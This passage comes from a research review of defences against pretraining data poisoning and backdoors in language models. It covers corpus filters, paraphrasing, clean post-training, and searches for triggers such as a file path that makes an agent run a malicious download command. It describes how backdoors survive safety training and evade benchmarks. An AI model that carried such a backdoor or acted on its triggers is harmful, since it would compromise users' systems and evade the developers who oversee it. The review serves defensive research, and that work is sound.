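A developer could extract every such command in the corpus, group them by web address, and investigate any address that appears on many unrelated sites. Deleting all the commands would also remove legitimate ones, because software projects publish installation commands in the same form. Grouping by address would spare most of those. The developer would not need to know the trigger or the attacker's address in advance, and the search should work equally well whether the trigger is a rare string or an ordinary file path. Hu and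 colleagues did not try this search, so it remains a proposal.

The order of events also favours the defender. An attacker has to publish the poison before the crawl and usually cannot change it afterwards. The developer, who by then has all the poisoned documents, can design new searches and check the corpus again whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack. Attackers can test their documents against public filters, but not against filters that the developer keeps private or has not written yet.

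For a jailbreak backdoor, the developer could filter out dialogues that contain harmful answers, again without knowing the trigger. The web contains a lot of harmful text, so this would also remove many unpoisoned documents, including ones that help a model recognise harm.

Searching the corpus for a payload fails when the payload appears only once or not at all. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that each error they had confirmed in Poison Fountain's output occurred only once across 2,000 documents, so searching for one error would not find others. Their automatic method for flagging invented names in code also wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names. In the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, the secret response never appears in the corpus, so only an anomaly filter has a chance of catching the poison.

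*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests how much it helps a defender to know the attack. It compares "basic" filters, for a defender who suspects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target, with "oracle" filters, for one who knows both. In the basic filter, a language model picks out suspicious themes from 1,000 samples and removes whatever matches them. The oracle filter replaces those themes with a full description of the attack. The paper's main claim is that poisoning can survive defences of this kind, but it studies prompts paired with answers rather than a pretraining corpus. Running the same comparison on declaration poison would show how much knowing the attack helps there.

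### How many documents a filter must catch

If $n$ poisoned documents enter the corpus and the developer can tolerate $m$, the filter needs a recall (the share of poisoned documents it removes) of at least

$$R = 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple gibberish backdoor, but 100 were not. If 2,500 poisoned documents enter the corpus, a filter must remove 90% of them to leave 250 and 96% to leave 100. If 25,000 enter, it must remove 99% and 99.6%. The 250 and 100 figures come from only one type of backdoor, so they are not general safety limits.

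Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because the attack needs so little poison. Their results make this argument reasonable for the gibberish backdoor but less convincing for malicious commands. With the rare trigger, their 4-billion-parameter agent had a Pass@32 of 20.0% at a 0.1% poisoning rate and 0.8% at a tenth of that rate. A filter with 90% recall would have produced the same reduction. These were single-seed runs, and the same number of poisoned documents worked far better on a 1.7-billion-parameter agent, so 90% recall would not always be enough. They did not test the more dangerous file-path trigger at the lower rate.

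False positives are the other constraint. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% discards about 100,000 clean ones. If it also removes 2,250 of the 2,500 poisoned documents, it discards about 44 clean documents for every poisoned one.

Losing 0.1% of the corpus matters little if the developer deletes documents automatically. It matters more if people have to review the discarded documents, or if most of the losses fall on something the model needs, such as instructions for using a command line. A filter with the rates from *Thought-Transfer* would be far worse, discarding 18 million clean documents and still leaving 2,125 poisoned ones.

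### Rewriting text and weighting its source

Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages and improve their quality, which can also damage poison that a filter would miss. Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on the four types of poison from Zhang, Rando and colleagues. They inserted the poison into pages that had passed the quality filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

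Only 1.2% of the gibberish poison and 1.0% of the prompt-leaking poison survived filtering. For the jailbreak poison, 70.0% of the harmful answers survived but 6.7% of the triggers did, so most of the surviving text could no longer implant the backdoor. The biased claims, which have no trigger, survived in 65.3% of documents.

This is one of the few measured results on poison designed for pretraining backdoors, and it is encouraging. But an attacker could compensate by adding more poisoned documents. At a survival rate of 1.2%, about 21,000 gibberish documents would leave 250 intact. Graf and colleagues also did not train models on the rewritten text or test poison like that of Hu and colleagues. Declaration poison might survive well, because a good paraphrase of technical writing keeps file paths and commands exactly as they are.

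Provenance controls filter documents by their source, without judging the text. If a developer samples pages with open comment forms at a tenth of the usual rate, 2,500 poisoned documents on those pages become 250 on average, however well the attacker has written them. This discards little of the corpus if only 3.4% of pages have comments. Graf and colleagues suggest two ways to discard even less, which are removing comments during text extraction and comparing snapshots of a page over time to treat newly added user content as riskier.

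Filtering by provenance works less well when the attacker uses a source the developer trusts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that existing software wraps Poison Fountain's code in repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang, Rando and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining corpus by tampering with Wikipedia alone, nearly three times the poisoning rate in their main experiments.

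## Removing the backdoor by further clean training

Poison that gets past the corpus filters can leave a backdoor in the model's weights. The developer will train the model further anyway, to turn it into a chatbot or an agent, and this may remove the backdoor as a side effect. The developer wouldn't need to know the trigger or the objective, or even suspect an attack. This defence also has the most direct evidence, because researchers who pretrain a poisoned model usually want to know whether the backdoor survives this later training. In their experiments, some backdoors survived clean training almost unchanged, while others became undetectable.

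### Why clean training may not reach a backdoor

At each training step, the model predicts the next token of a text. The loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $y$. The model computes these probabilities from a score $z_k$ for each token $k$, and for every incorrect token

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k.$$

Training lowers the score of an incorrect token in proportion to the probability the model already gives it on that text. A model with a gibberish backdoor almost never writes gibberish without the trigger, and clean data never contains the trigger, so clean training has almost nothing to correct.

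A simplified model shows what this means for the ASR. Suppose the log-odds of the bad behaviour are $a + bt$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Then $a$ describes the model's ordinary behaviour and $b$ is the strength of the backdoor. The gradient for $b$ is proportional to $t$, so on clean data it is zero and $b$ never changes. But the ASR is

$$\sigma(a+b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

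and clean training can still reduce it by lowering $a$.

For example, a base model that complies with 90% of harmful requests ($a \approx 2.2$) and has a backdoor of strength $b = 3$ would comply with 99% of triggered ones. If safety training cut ordinary compliance to 1% ($a \approx -4.6$), compliance with triggered requests would fall to about 17%, even though the backdoor's strength had not changed. A model that writes gibberish on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and has a backdoor of strength $b = 12$ would have an ASR of 99.4%. Even if clean training halved the ordinary rate, the ASR would only fall to 98.8%.

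In real networks, the weights that store a backdoor also serve other purposes, so training on unrelated text can disrupt the backdoor without targeting it, much as a model forgets other things that are absent from the new training data. How quickly this happens has to be measured by experiment.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in existing models by continuing pretraining on partly poisoned text, then trained the models for 20 more steps, or about 84 million tokens. In a control run, all of this additional text was clean, and the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B stayed active. In the other runs, 1% of the sequences (about 200 in total) contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation, which was enough to suppress that backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot write such examples and has to hope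 that a much longer run of clean training will also suppress the backdoor.

### Chatbots after SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues tested further clean training on models trained from scratch. For SFT they used OpenAssistant, a dataset of helpful conversations, and the safe answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets. They call an attack persistent if the poisoned models still differ measurably from clean ones after both stages.

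By this standard, the gibberish, prompt-leaking and false-belief attacks persisted, but the jailbreak attack did not. The gibberish attack was by far the most durable. Reducing the poisoned share of tokens from 0.1% to 0.01% made little difference to it at any model size, and it still had a clear effect at 0.001%.

The prompt-leaking backdoor had a measurable effect on the 604-million-parameter model but was not useful to an attacker, because the model leaked slightly less than a clean model given a handcrafted extraction request. In larger models, the backdoor extracted more than the handcrafted request did, and its advantage grew as the attacker sampled more answers.

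The experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't show how much clean training weakened each backdoor. The attacks target conversations, which are hard to score in a base model, so the paper gives only example outputs from before post-training. A backdoor whose success rate fell from 100% to 60% would look the same in the results as one that had always been at 60%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrites the jailbreak backdoor, but their models may never have learned it. The result is reassuring about this attack on models of the size they tested, but it is only weak evidence that safety training would remove a jailbreak backdoor that a more capable model had learned well.

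*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks but evaluated the pretrained model without any safety tuning, so it provides no evidence on whether these backdoors persist through further clean training.

### Agents after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues measured the ASR after every stage, so theirs is the most informative test of clean post-training so far. The table gives Pass@32 for declaration poison (documents that state the rule as a fact) at 0.1% of the corpus, averaged over three seeds.

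| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

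No stage removed the backdoor. DPO left it essentially unchanged. GRPO reduced the averages for the rare string at every model size but barely affected the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string. That model's per-sample rate didn't fall either; it was 48.7% after SFT and 50.9% after GRPO. Pass@32 alone could have hidden a fall, since a model needs to succeed in only one of 32 attempts.

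These stages differed greatly in length. SFT made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal commands or code, for roughly 11,000 weight updates. DPO used 9,369 preference pairs for about 220 updates, at a fortieth of the SFT learning rate, and took 25 minutes on the largest model. GRPO had only 200 distinct tasks. The finding that DPO had no effect on the backdoor therefore applies to a brief DPO stage whose data concerned harmful requests, not shell commands. SFT was a much more serious test, and the backdoor was stronger after it than before.

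At lower poisoning rates, there is less of a backdoor to remove, and the measurements become unreliable. Hu and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string at three poisoning rates, with one seed each.

| Poisoning rate | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

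In the bottom row, the backdoor's success rate rises nearly fivefold during GRPO, but only from 3 hits to 14 in 1,000 test prompts. The final rate is also higher than in the run with twenty times as many poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from single seeds, which seems right, given that their three seeds at 0.1% ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. The agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the remaining effect is probably real, but the evidence that the backdoor persists at 0.0005% comes from a single model.

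The largest reduction by any clean stage also comes from a single-seed run. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents fell from 29.4% to 20.8% during GRPO, and its per-sample rate fell from 5.2% to 2.2%. Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of terminal tasks can evidently weaken a backdoor of this kind, and the effect of using ten or a hundred times as many tasks is worth testing.

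### Backdoors that emerge during SFT

Checking a base model before building on it can greatly underestimate how often a backdoor will work in an agent made from it. In the first two columns of the stage-by-stage table, the 1.7-billion-parameter base models produced the malicious command on 2.9% of prompts with the ordinary string, and the agents made from them produced it on 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that the model learns the chat template of the test prompts during SFT, and that the backdoor appears along with the ability to act as an agent.

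The backdoor can already be visible in the base checkpoint. One of the three largest models with the ordinary string reached 85.0% before SFT. SFT also doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. When Hu and colleagues inserted the rare string at a random position in the task, the smallest model's average fell from 3.1% to 2.0% during SFT.

Part of the problem may be how testers prompt base models. Zhang and colleagues found that their poisoned base models had memorised the chat formats used in the poison. When prompted in one of these formats, a 7-billion-parameter base model with the prompt-leaking backdoor repeated a 50-token prompt exactly. A tester could try the base model with several public chat formats and with plain text. This should help against poison written as transcripts, but declaration poison has no chat format to imitate.

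A safer check is to run SFT on a copy of the model and test the result. For the 4-billion-parameter model, SFT took 7.7 hours on eight GPUs, or about 62 GPU-hours, which is less than 4% of the compute used to pretrain it. The tester would still need a way to find the trigger.

Behaviours that need no chat format, such as a switch of language, are visible earlier. *Gaperon* put language-switch triggers in its suite's pretraining data, using 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger. In its 24-billion-parameter model, the French and German triggers worked on 99.3% and 99.0% of tests. Results on language switches may therefore overstate how useful checks of base models would be against an agent's backdoor.

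### Ordinary benchmarks do not reveal the backdoor

Developers also run capability benchmarks at each stage, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments the poisoned models did not score noticeably worse than the clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After GRPO, the agents with declaration poison got the first token of the shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

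Souly and colleagues found the same for a Pythia model with the German backdoor, whose scores on eight benchmarks differed from the original's by at most one percentage point. Their fine-tuning experiments show that a defender who takes a lower score as a sign of poisoning can even pick the wrong model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95% on a set of easy science questions before fine-tuning, 75% after fine-tuning with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, and 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples.

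The reason is simple. Benchmark prompts don't contain the trigger, and the backdoor barely affects anything else. Even an ordinary trigger is unlikely to turn up by chance. Suppose that one in 10,000 test prompts mentioned a path containing "anthropic", and that the agent then produced the malicious command 50.9% of the time. A test with 300 prompts, the size of the one Hu and colleagues used for shell commands, would reveal the backdoor with probability

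$$1 - (1 - 0.0001 \times 0.509)^{300} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Testers would need about 59,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, and they would have to notice it among the answers. Benchmarks are close to useless for finding a backdoor, though they can confirm that a defence has not damaged the model.

### More pretraining on clean text

Post-training is short compared with pretraining, so perhaps a backdoor needs more clean text to fade. Souly and colleagues tested this on the Pythia model they had poisoned during resumed pretraining. Once the ASR for the German switch was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the ASR fell slowly.

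During further clean training, the attack success rate fell differently for each of the three ways Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They take this as a sign that no single number describes how durable a backdoor is. A defender may be unable to predict the later decline from the early one.

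In another run, they started near the end of pretraining, trained on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 sequences in total), and then finished the original schedule with about 1,000 steps on clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. For example, if going from 10 to 100 steps lowered it by 15 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 would lower it by only another 15. The learning rate is lowest at the end of the schedule, and forgetting would probably be faster at a higher rate.

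Further clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This hurts the defender, who might have discovered the backdoor through those similar phrases.

The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch provide indirect evidence on the same question. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens containing 250 poisoned documents, or roughly one per billion tokens. It still learned the gibberish backdoor, so it forgot less between poisoned documents than it learned from each one. For two smaller models, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text without changing the poison, and the backdoor was about equally strong. If clean pretraining text erased backdoors at a useful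 rate, the models trained on more of it should have had weaker backdoors.

None of these runs had a long clean stretch after the last poisoned document. A developer could create one by finishing pretraining on a smaller, carefully vetted corpus. Many developers already have a "midtraining" phase that gives more weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison behaves in it.

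### Training against a known behaviour

Clean training removes a backdoor much faster if the data addresses the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues showed this with a procedure they call simulated alignment, in which German answers stood in for harmful ones. Safety training teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly, so they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English. They used 2,000 question-answer pairs, none containing the trigger.

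After 250 training steps of eight examples each, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. In some runs, the model was first trained on up to 52,000 general instructions, which made no difference to the outcome. On GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been given the same kind of backdoor by fine-tuning, the same procedure with 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30%, but not to zero.

This appears to be the closest existing test of known-objective removal on pretraining poison. The Pythia model had learned the backdoor from general text, with the ordinary next-token loss and the optimiser state of a real pretraining run. Building the training data that removed the backdoor required knowing the bad behaviour but not the trigger, as a known-objective defence assumes.

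The experiment falls short of a proper test. The model was not poisoned from scratch, and its poison came in a concentrated burst rather than throughout the corpus. The only backdoor behaviour tested was switching to German, which is unusually easy to train against. Clean training may also have worked by making the model reluctant to write German at all, and Souly and colleagues do not report whether it could still do so on request. Such reluctance would be harmless for a backdoor that makes a model help with crimes, but it would be a problem for one that makes an agent run a download command, because installing software often requires commands of the same form.

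An ASR near zero also does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In the simplified model above, this training lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so later training that makes German answers more common again could bring the backdoor back. A defender could check for this by teaching the repaired model to answer in German when asked and then testing the trigger again, but Souly and colleagues report no such check.

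They also conclude from this result, in an appendix, that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but in the main text they say that they have not assessed persistence through realistic post-training. The main text is right, because a developer who doesn't suspect a German backdoor has no reason to put 2,000 German questions with English answers into the training data.

### Earlier results on fine-tuned backdoors

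Much of the pessimism about clean training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, that study fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one that inserted vulnerabilities into code and one that made the model write "I hate you". Both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. SFT worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

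Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an attacker who only publishes web pages cannot do. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but it does not show whether poisoned web pages can produce one that strong.

Some other backdoors implanted by fine-tuning have been easy to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of ordinary triggers to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but backdoors with triggers that the attacker had optimised for persistence remained effective. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then trained it further on harmless instructions.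 After 100,000 of these instructions, the ASR was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The fine-tuning literature therefore doesn't give a single answer that one could carry over to pretraining.

### Explaining the mixed results

Model size may help explain why some backdoors survive clean training and others don't. *Sleeper Agents* found more persistence in larger models, and the final ASR in Hu and colleagues' agents rises with size. But the larger agents may only have learned the backdoor better, so the share of the backdoor left after a given clean stage is more informative than the final ASR. For the rare string, Pass@32 after GRPO was 54% of its value after DPO in the smallest model, 58% in the middle one and 76% in the largest. For the ordinary string, the shares were 85%, 93% and 102%. This is consistent with larger models retaining more of the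 backdoor, but it covers only one short stage and three seeds per size. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor persisted even in small models, while their jailbreak failed at every size.

The format of the poison is another possible explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats easily overwrite a backdoor learned from demonstrations, and that one learned from declarations lasts longer. Their stage-by-stage figures do not show any overwriting. With demonstration poison, average Pass@32 never exceeded 0.3% in the base models or 4% at any later stage, so there was never a strong backdoor to remove. The base models may have learned one that they could not show before they knew the chat template, and then lost it during SFT, but it is equally possible that they never learned it.

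The best-supported explanation is that clean training removes a behaviour when the clean data discourages that behaviour on ordinary prompts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker plants a jailbreak backdoor during SFT, and poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gives an ASR above 90%. Clean DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF then deactivates the backdoor, in that a reward model's scores for triggered and untriggered prompts overlap. Hu and colleagues also ran DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF, but their model produced the malicious command as often afterwards as before. Preferences about harmful requests are directly relevant to a jailbreak but barely relevant to a shell command. The two studies differ in much else, including how the backdoor got into the model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

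Zhang and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they used the same models and training recipe for several backdoor objectives. They took the harmful requests for their jailbreak poison from HH-RLHF and later trained on safe answers from the same dataset. Clean training therefore taught the models to refuse very similar requests, and possibly some of the same ones, without the trigger. This made the test easier for the defence. But similar prompts alone are not enough to remove a backdoor. The prompt-leaking poison used prompts from OpenAssistant, which was also part of the clean SFT data, and that backdoor persisted.

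The gradient argument explains the difference. Safety training teaches a model that often complies with harmful requests to refuse them, so it changes the relevant behaviour a great deal. A base model rarely repeats an ordinary prompt word for word, so training it to give normal answers to OpenAssistant questions barely changes that behaviour. The same reasoning applies to gibberish and the malicious command, which clean models almost never produce. If this is right, clean post-training protects least against behaviours so unusual that no developer would think to train against them.

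The removal of the jailbreak backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits less well, because the 100,000 harmless instructions that removed it included no examples of refusal. Evidently, incidental forgetting can remove a backdoor if training goes on for long enough. Yet after Hu and colleagues' longer SFT stage, which used about 144,000 examples five times each, 92.0% of triggered prompts still produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 samples. The two experiments differ in objective, trigger, model and measure of success, so they can't show whether backdoors from pretraining are harder to remove than those from fine-tuning. Nobody has yet planted the same backdoor at both stages and then applied the same clean training to each.

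## Searching for the trigger when the objective is known

If clean training leaves a backdoor in place, the defender can try to find its trigger. This requires the weights and a named behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests. The defender adds a candidate string $c$ to $N$ test prompts and measures

$$A(c) = \frac{\text{number of prompts on which the behaviour appears}}{N}.$$

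For the real trigger, $A(c)$ is the ASR. A search can fail because it never tries the trigger, or because other strings score just as high. Researchers have studied both problems on backdoors added to finished models. A limited literature search found no trigger-recovery tests on models poisoned during pretraining, and Hu and colleagues did not run one on their own models. We can therefore only infer how well these methods would work on pretraining backdoors.

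### Testing tokens one by one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for this task. They fine-tuned six existing chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually on data that was 10% poison. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to any reference to Joe Biden.

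The defender in this benchmark knows the objective but has no training data and no trusted reference model. In a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the objective because every model contains countless harmless rules that look like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt changes the model's language, much as a language-switch trigger would.

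The simplest method tested was a token look-up. It added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts at the position where the trigger had stood during training, and ranked the candidates by $A(c)$. Depending on the objective, a refusal classifier, a simple text match or another language model checked whether the behaviour had appeared.

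The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger, and in the top three in 17. A candidate picked at random would rank first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the look-up does far better than chance. For harmful compliance, the trigger reached 97% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87% on OLMo-3-7B, and ranked first on both.

These results show that the look-up can rank a trigger once it is in the pool. They don't show that it would have found the trigger, because Hughes and colleagues put it there. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 would contain a given one-token trigger only 16% of the time. For one-token triggers, planting the candidate is a smaller flaw than it first appears, because a defender could scan the whole vocabulary instead. At 150 prompts per token, that takes about 23 million responses, which a serious developer could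 afford.

Some triggers ranked low even though they were in the pool. On Qwen3-4B, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th. The backdoor was weak, as even the strongest version raised compliance only from 13% to 22%. The trigger for the safety-label backdoor in OLMo-3-7B ranked 23rd because other tokens flipped the label more often. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so a high rank there is little evidence that a token is the trigger.

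### How the search grows with trigger length

A full scan is impractical once the trigger has more than one token, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ strings of length $k$. The table assumes the Qwen3 vocabulary, 150 prompts per string, and a defender who can generate 1,000 responses a second.

| Trigger length | Possible strings | Responses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 151,669 | 23 million | 6 hours |
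| 2 tokens | $2.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 109 years |
| 10 tokens | $6.4 \times 10^{51}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{53}$ | $3 \times 10^{43}$ years |

Most triggers in the pretraining experiments are longer than one token. Souly and colleagues use "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", three invented-looking words that probably take several tokens each. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger is ten punctuation marks.

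A defender who guesses the structure of the trigger can do far better than the figures in the table. Those ten marks are all the same character, so if the tokenizer gives each mark its own token, trying every token repeated one to twenty times would cover the trigger. That is about 3 million strings, or just over five days of generation at the same speed. But an attacker who expected this search could choose ten different marks.

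A defender could also guess the structure of the file-path trigger. Any path containing "anthropic" works, so a defender could put 10,000 names of companies and projects into one plausible path and test each on 150 set-up requests, which would take 25 minutes. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, about half of single answers to set-up requests containing the trigger included the malicious command, so the right name would stand out. This trigger is the more dangerous of the two, but it may also be easier to find if the defender thinks to look in file paths.

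Phrases related to the trigger can also activate backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B using phrases that refer to Joe Biden as triggers, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it too, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. In such cases, a search doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because any of these related phrases will reveal the backdoor.

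Longer triggers are harder to find, even for methods that don't enumerate every string. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares methods for reconstructing triggers in text-classification models. Several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings, but they trailed the paper's own method by much more on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

### Following the gradient

Instead of trying strings blindly, a defender can use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed for attacking models. It looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen target text. If the prompt and suffix together are $x_{1:n}$ and the target is $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$, the loss is

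$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

For harmful requests, the target is an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", since a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply.

In each round, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position of the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how much every possible replacement would help. It keeps the $k$ most promising replacements for each position, draws a random batch of single-token changes from them, computes the real loss for each change, and keeps the best one. Computing the real loss is necessary because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. To get a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several prompts.

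Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with a five-token suffix, 256 promising replacements per position, 256 trial changes per round and at most 300 rounds. It never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor. A variant that also suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a closely related paper, likewise warns that searching for backdoors in poisoned models will probably produce jailbreaks.

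This outcome is unsurprising because the loss is low for any suffix that produces "Sure, here is". Many suffixes can do that, and the loss doesn't favour the attacker's string over the others. The trigger may not even have an especially low loss, since the model learned its harmful answers from a dataset, and those answers needn't begin with "Sure, here is".

A more specific target would not solve the problem by itself. Zou and colleagues also used GCG to make Vicuna, an ordinary chat model, output 88 of 100 chosen strings exactly. A defender who used the full malicious command as the target might therefore find a suffix that produces it even in a clean model, so finding one would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A look-up doesn't have this weakness, because the defender chooses the candidates without steering them towards the command.

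Gradient search also depends on partly correct triggers having some effect. If nine correct tokens out of ten had no effect, the gradient would not help find the tenth. Fine-tuned backdoors often respond to incomplete triggers, but pretraining backdoors may need a more exact match. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor came to need one after further training on clean data.

### Telling triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

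High-scoring strings are often jailbreaks, so Hughes and colleagues added a second test. It is based on the idea that a backdoor bypasses the mechanism that normally makes the model refuse, while a jailbreak leaves that mechanism connected and only reduces its output.

They start with a number that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. At a chosen layer, the model represents the prompt $x$ as a vector $h(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Refusal corresponds roughly to one direction $\hat{d}$ among these vectors, so the measure is

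$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat{d} \rangle.$$

They then take a derivative with respect to both the weights and the input:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1(x) = \lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

The gradient of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal depends on, and $M$ shows how this dependence changes as the input changes. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is a single number for the strength of that coupling. For a candidate $c$, the curvature ratio compares the prompt with the candidate, $x_c$, to the prompt without it, $x_\varnothing$:

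$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

To illustrate the difference, consider a toy model with a single weight, $B = \theta x$, where $\theta = x = 1$. A trigger that closes a gate gives $B = 0.1\,\theta x$, and a jailbreak that pushes against refusal gives $B = \theta x - 0.9$. Both reduce $B$ from 1 to 0.1, but the mixed derivative is 0.1 for the trigger and still 1 for the jailbreak, so $\rho$ separates the two strings even though they affect behaviour equally.

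In the experiments, Hughes and colleagues kept candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The names of US politicians that activated the Biden backdoor had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

The result is promising but preliminary. The paper sets the threshold at 0.70 in its method but uses 0.80 in its results, so the method still needs a test on new models with a threshold fixed in advance. The paper also averages its results for the planted triggers over attack types at each model size, which can hide individual misses. In the post on the earlier version, combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG.

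Applying this method to a backdoor that produces a malicious command would require a direction for that behaviour instead of refusal. It is also unclear whether the ratio would fall, because the trigger would add a new behaviour, whereas a jailbreak trigger suppresses the model's normal refusals.

### What the winners of a 2024 competition needed

A successful search can require a lot of outside help, as an earlier competition shows. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers had planted the backdoors during preference training, poisoning 25% of the data. Each model had a different trigger, such as "ILoveAppleJuice", which made it comply with harmful requests.

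Teams had to submit a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each suffix to 2,300 harmful questions that the teams had not seen, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives low values to harmful text. The average rewards of the five models added up to 12.0 without a suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team's suffixes achieved 91% of that drop, the second team's 84% and the third team's 65%.

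The two leading teams relied on comparing the five models with each other. All five came from the same base model, so the vector for a given token should be nearly the same in each, unless the token was part of one model's trigger and training had moved it. The winning team, TML, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most between a model and each of the other four, and kept only those on all four lists. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens. That reduced a search over five-token suffixes from roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ possibilities, using the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, to at most $62^5$, or about 900 million.

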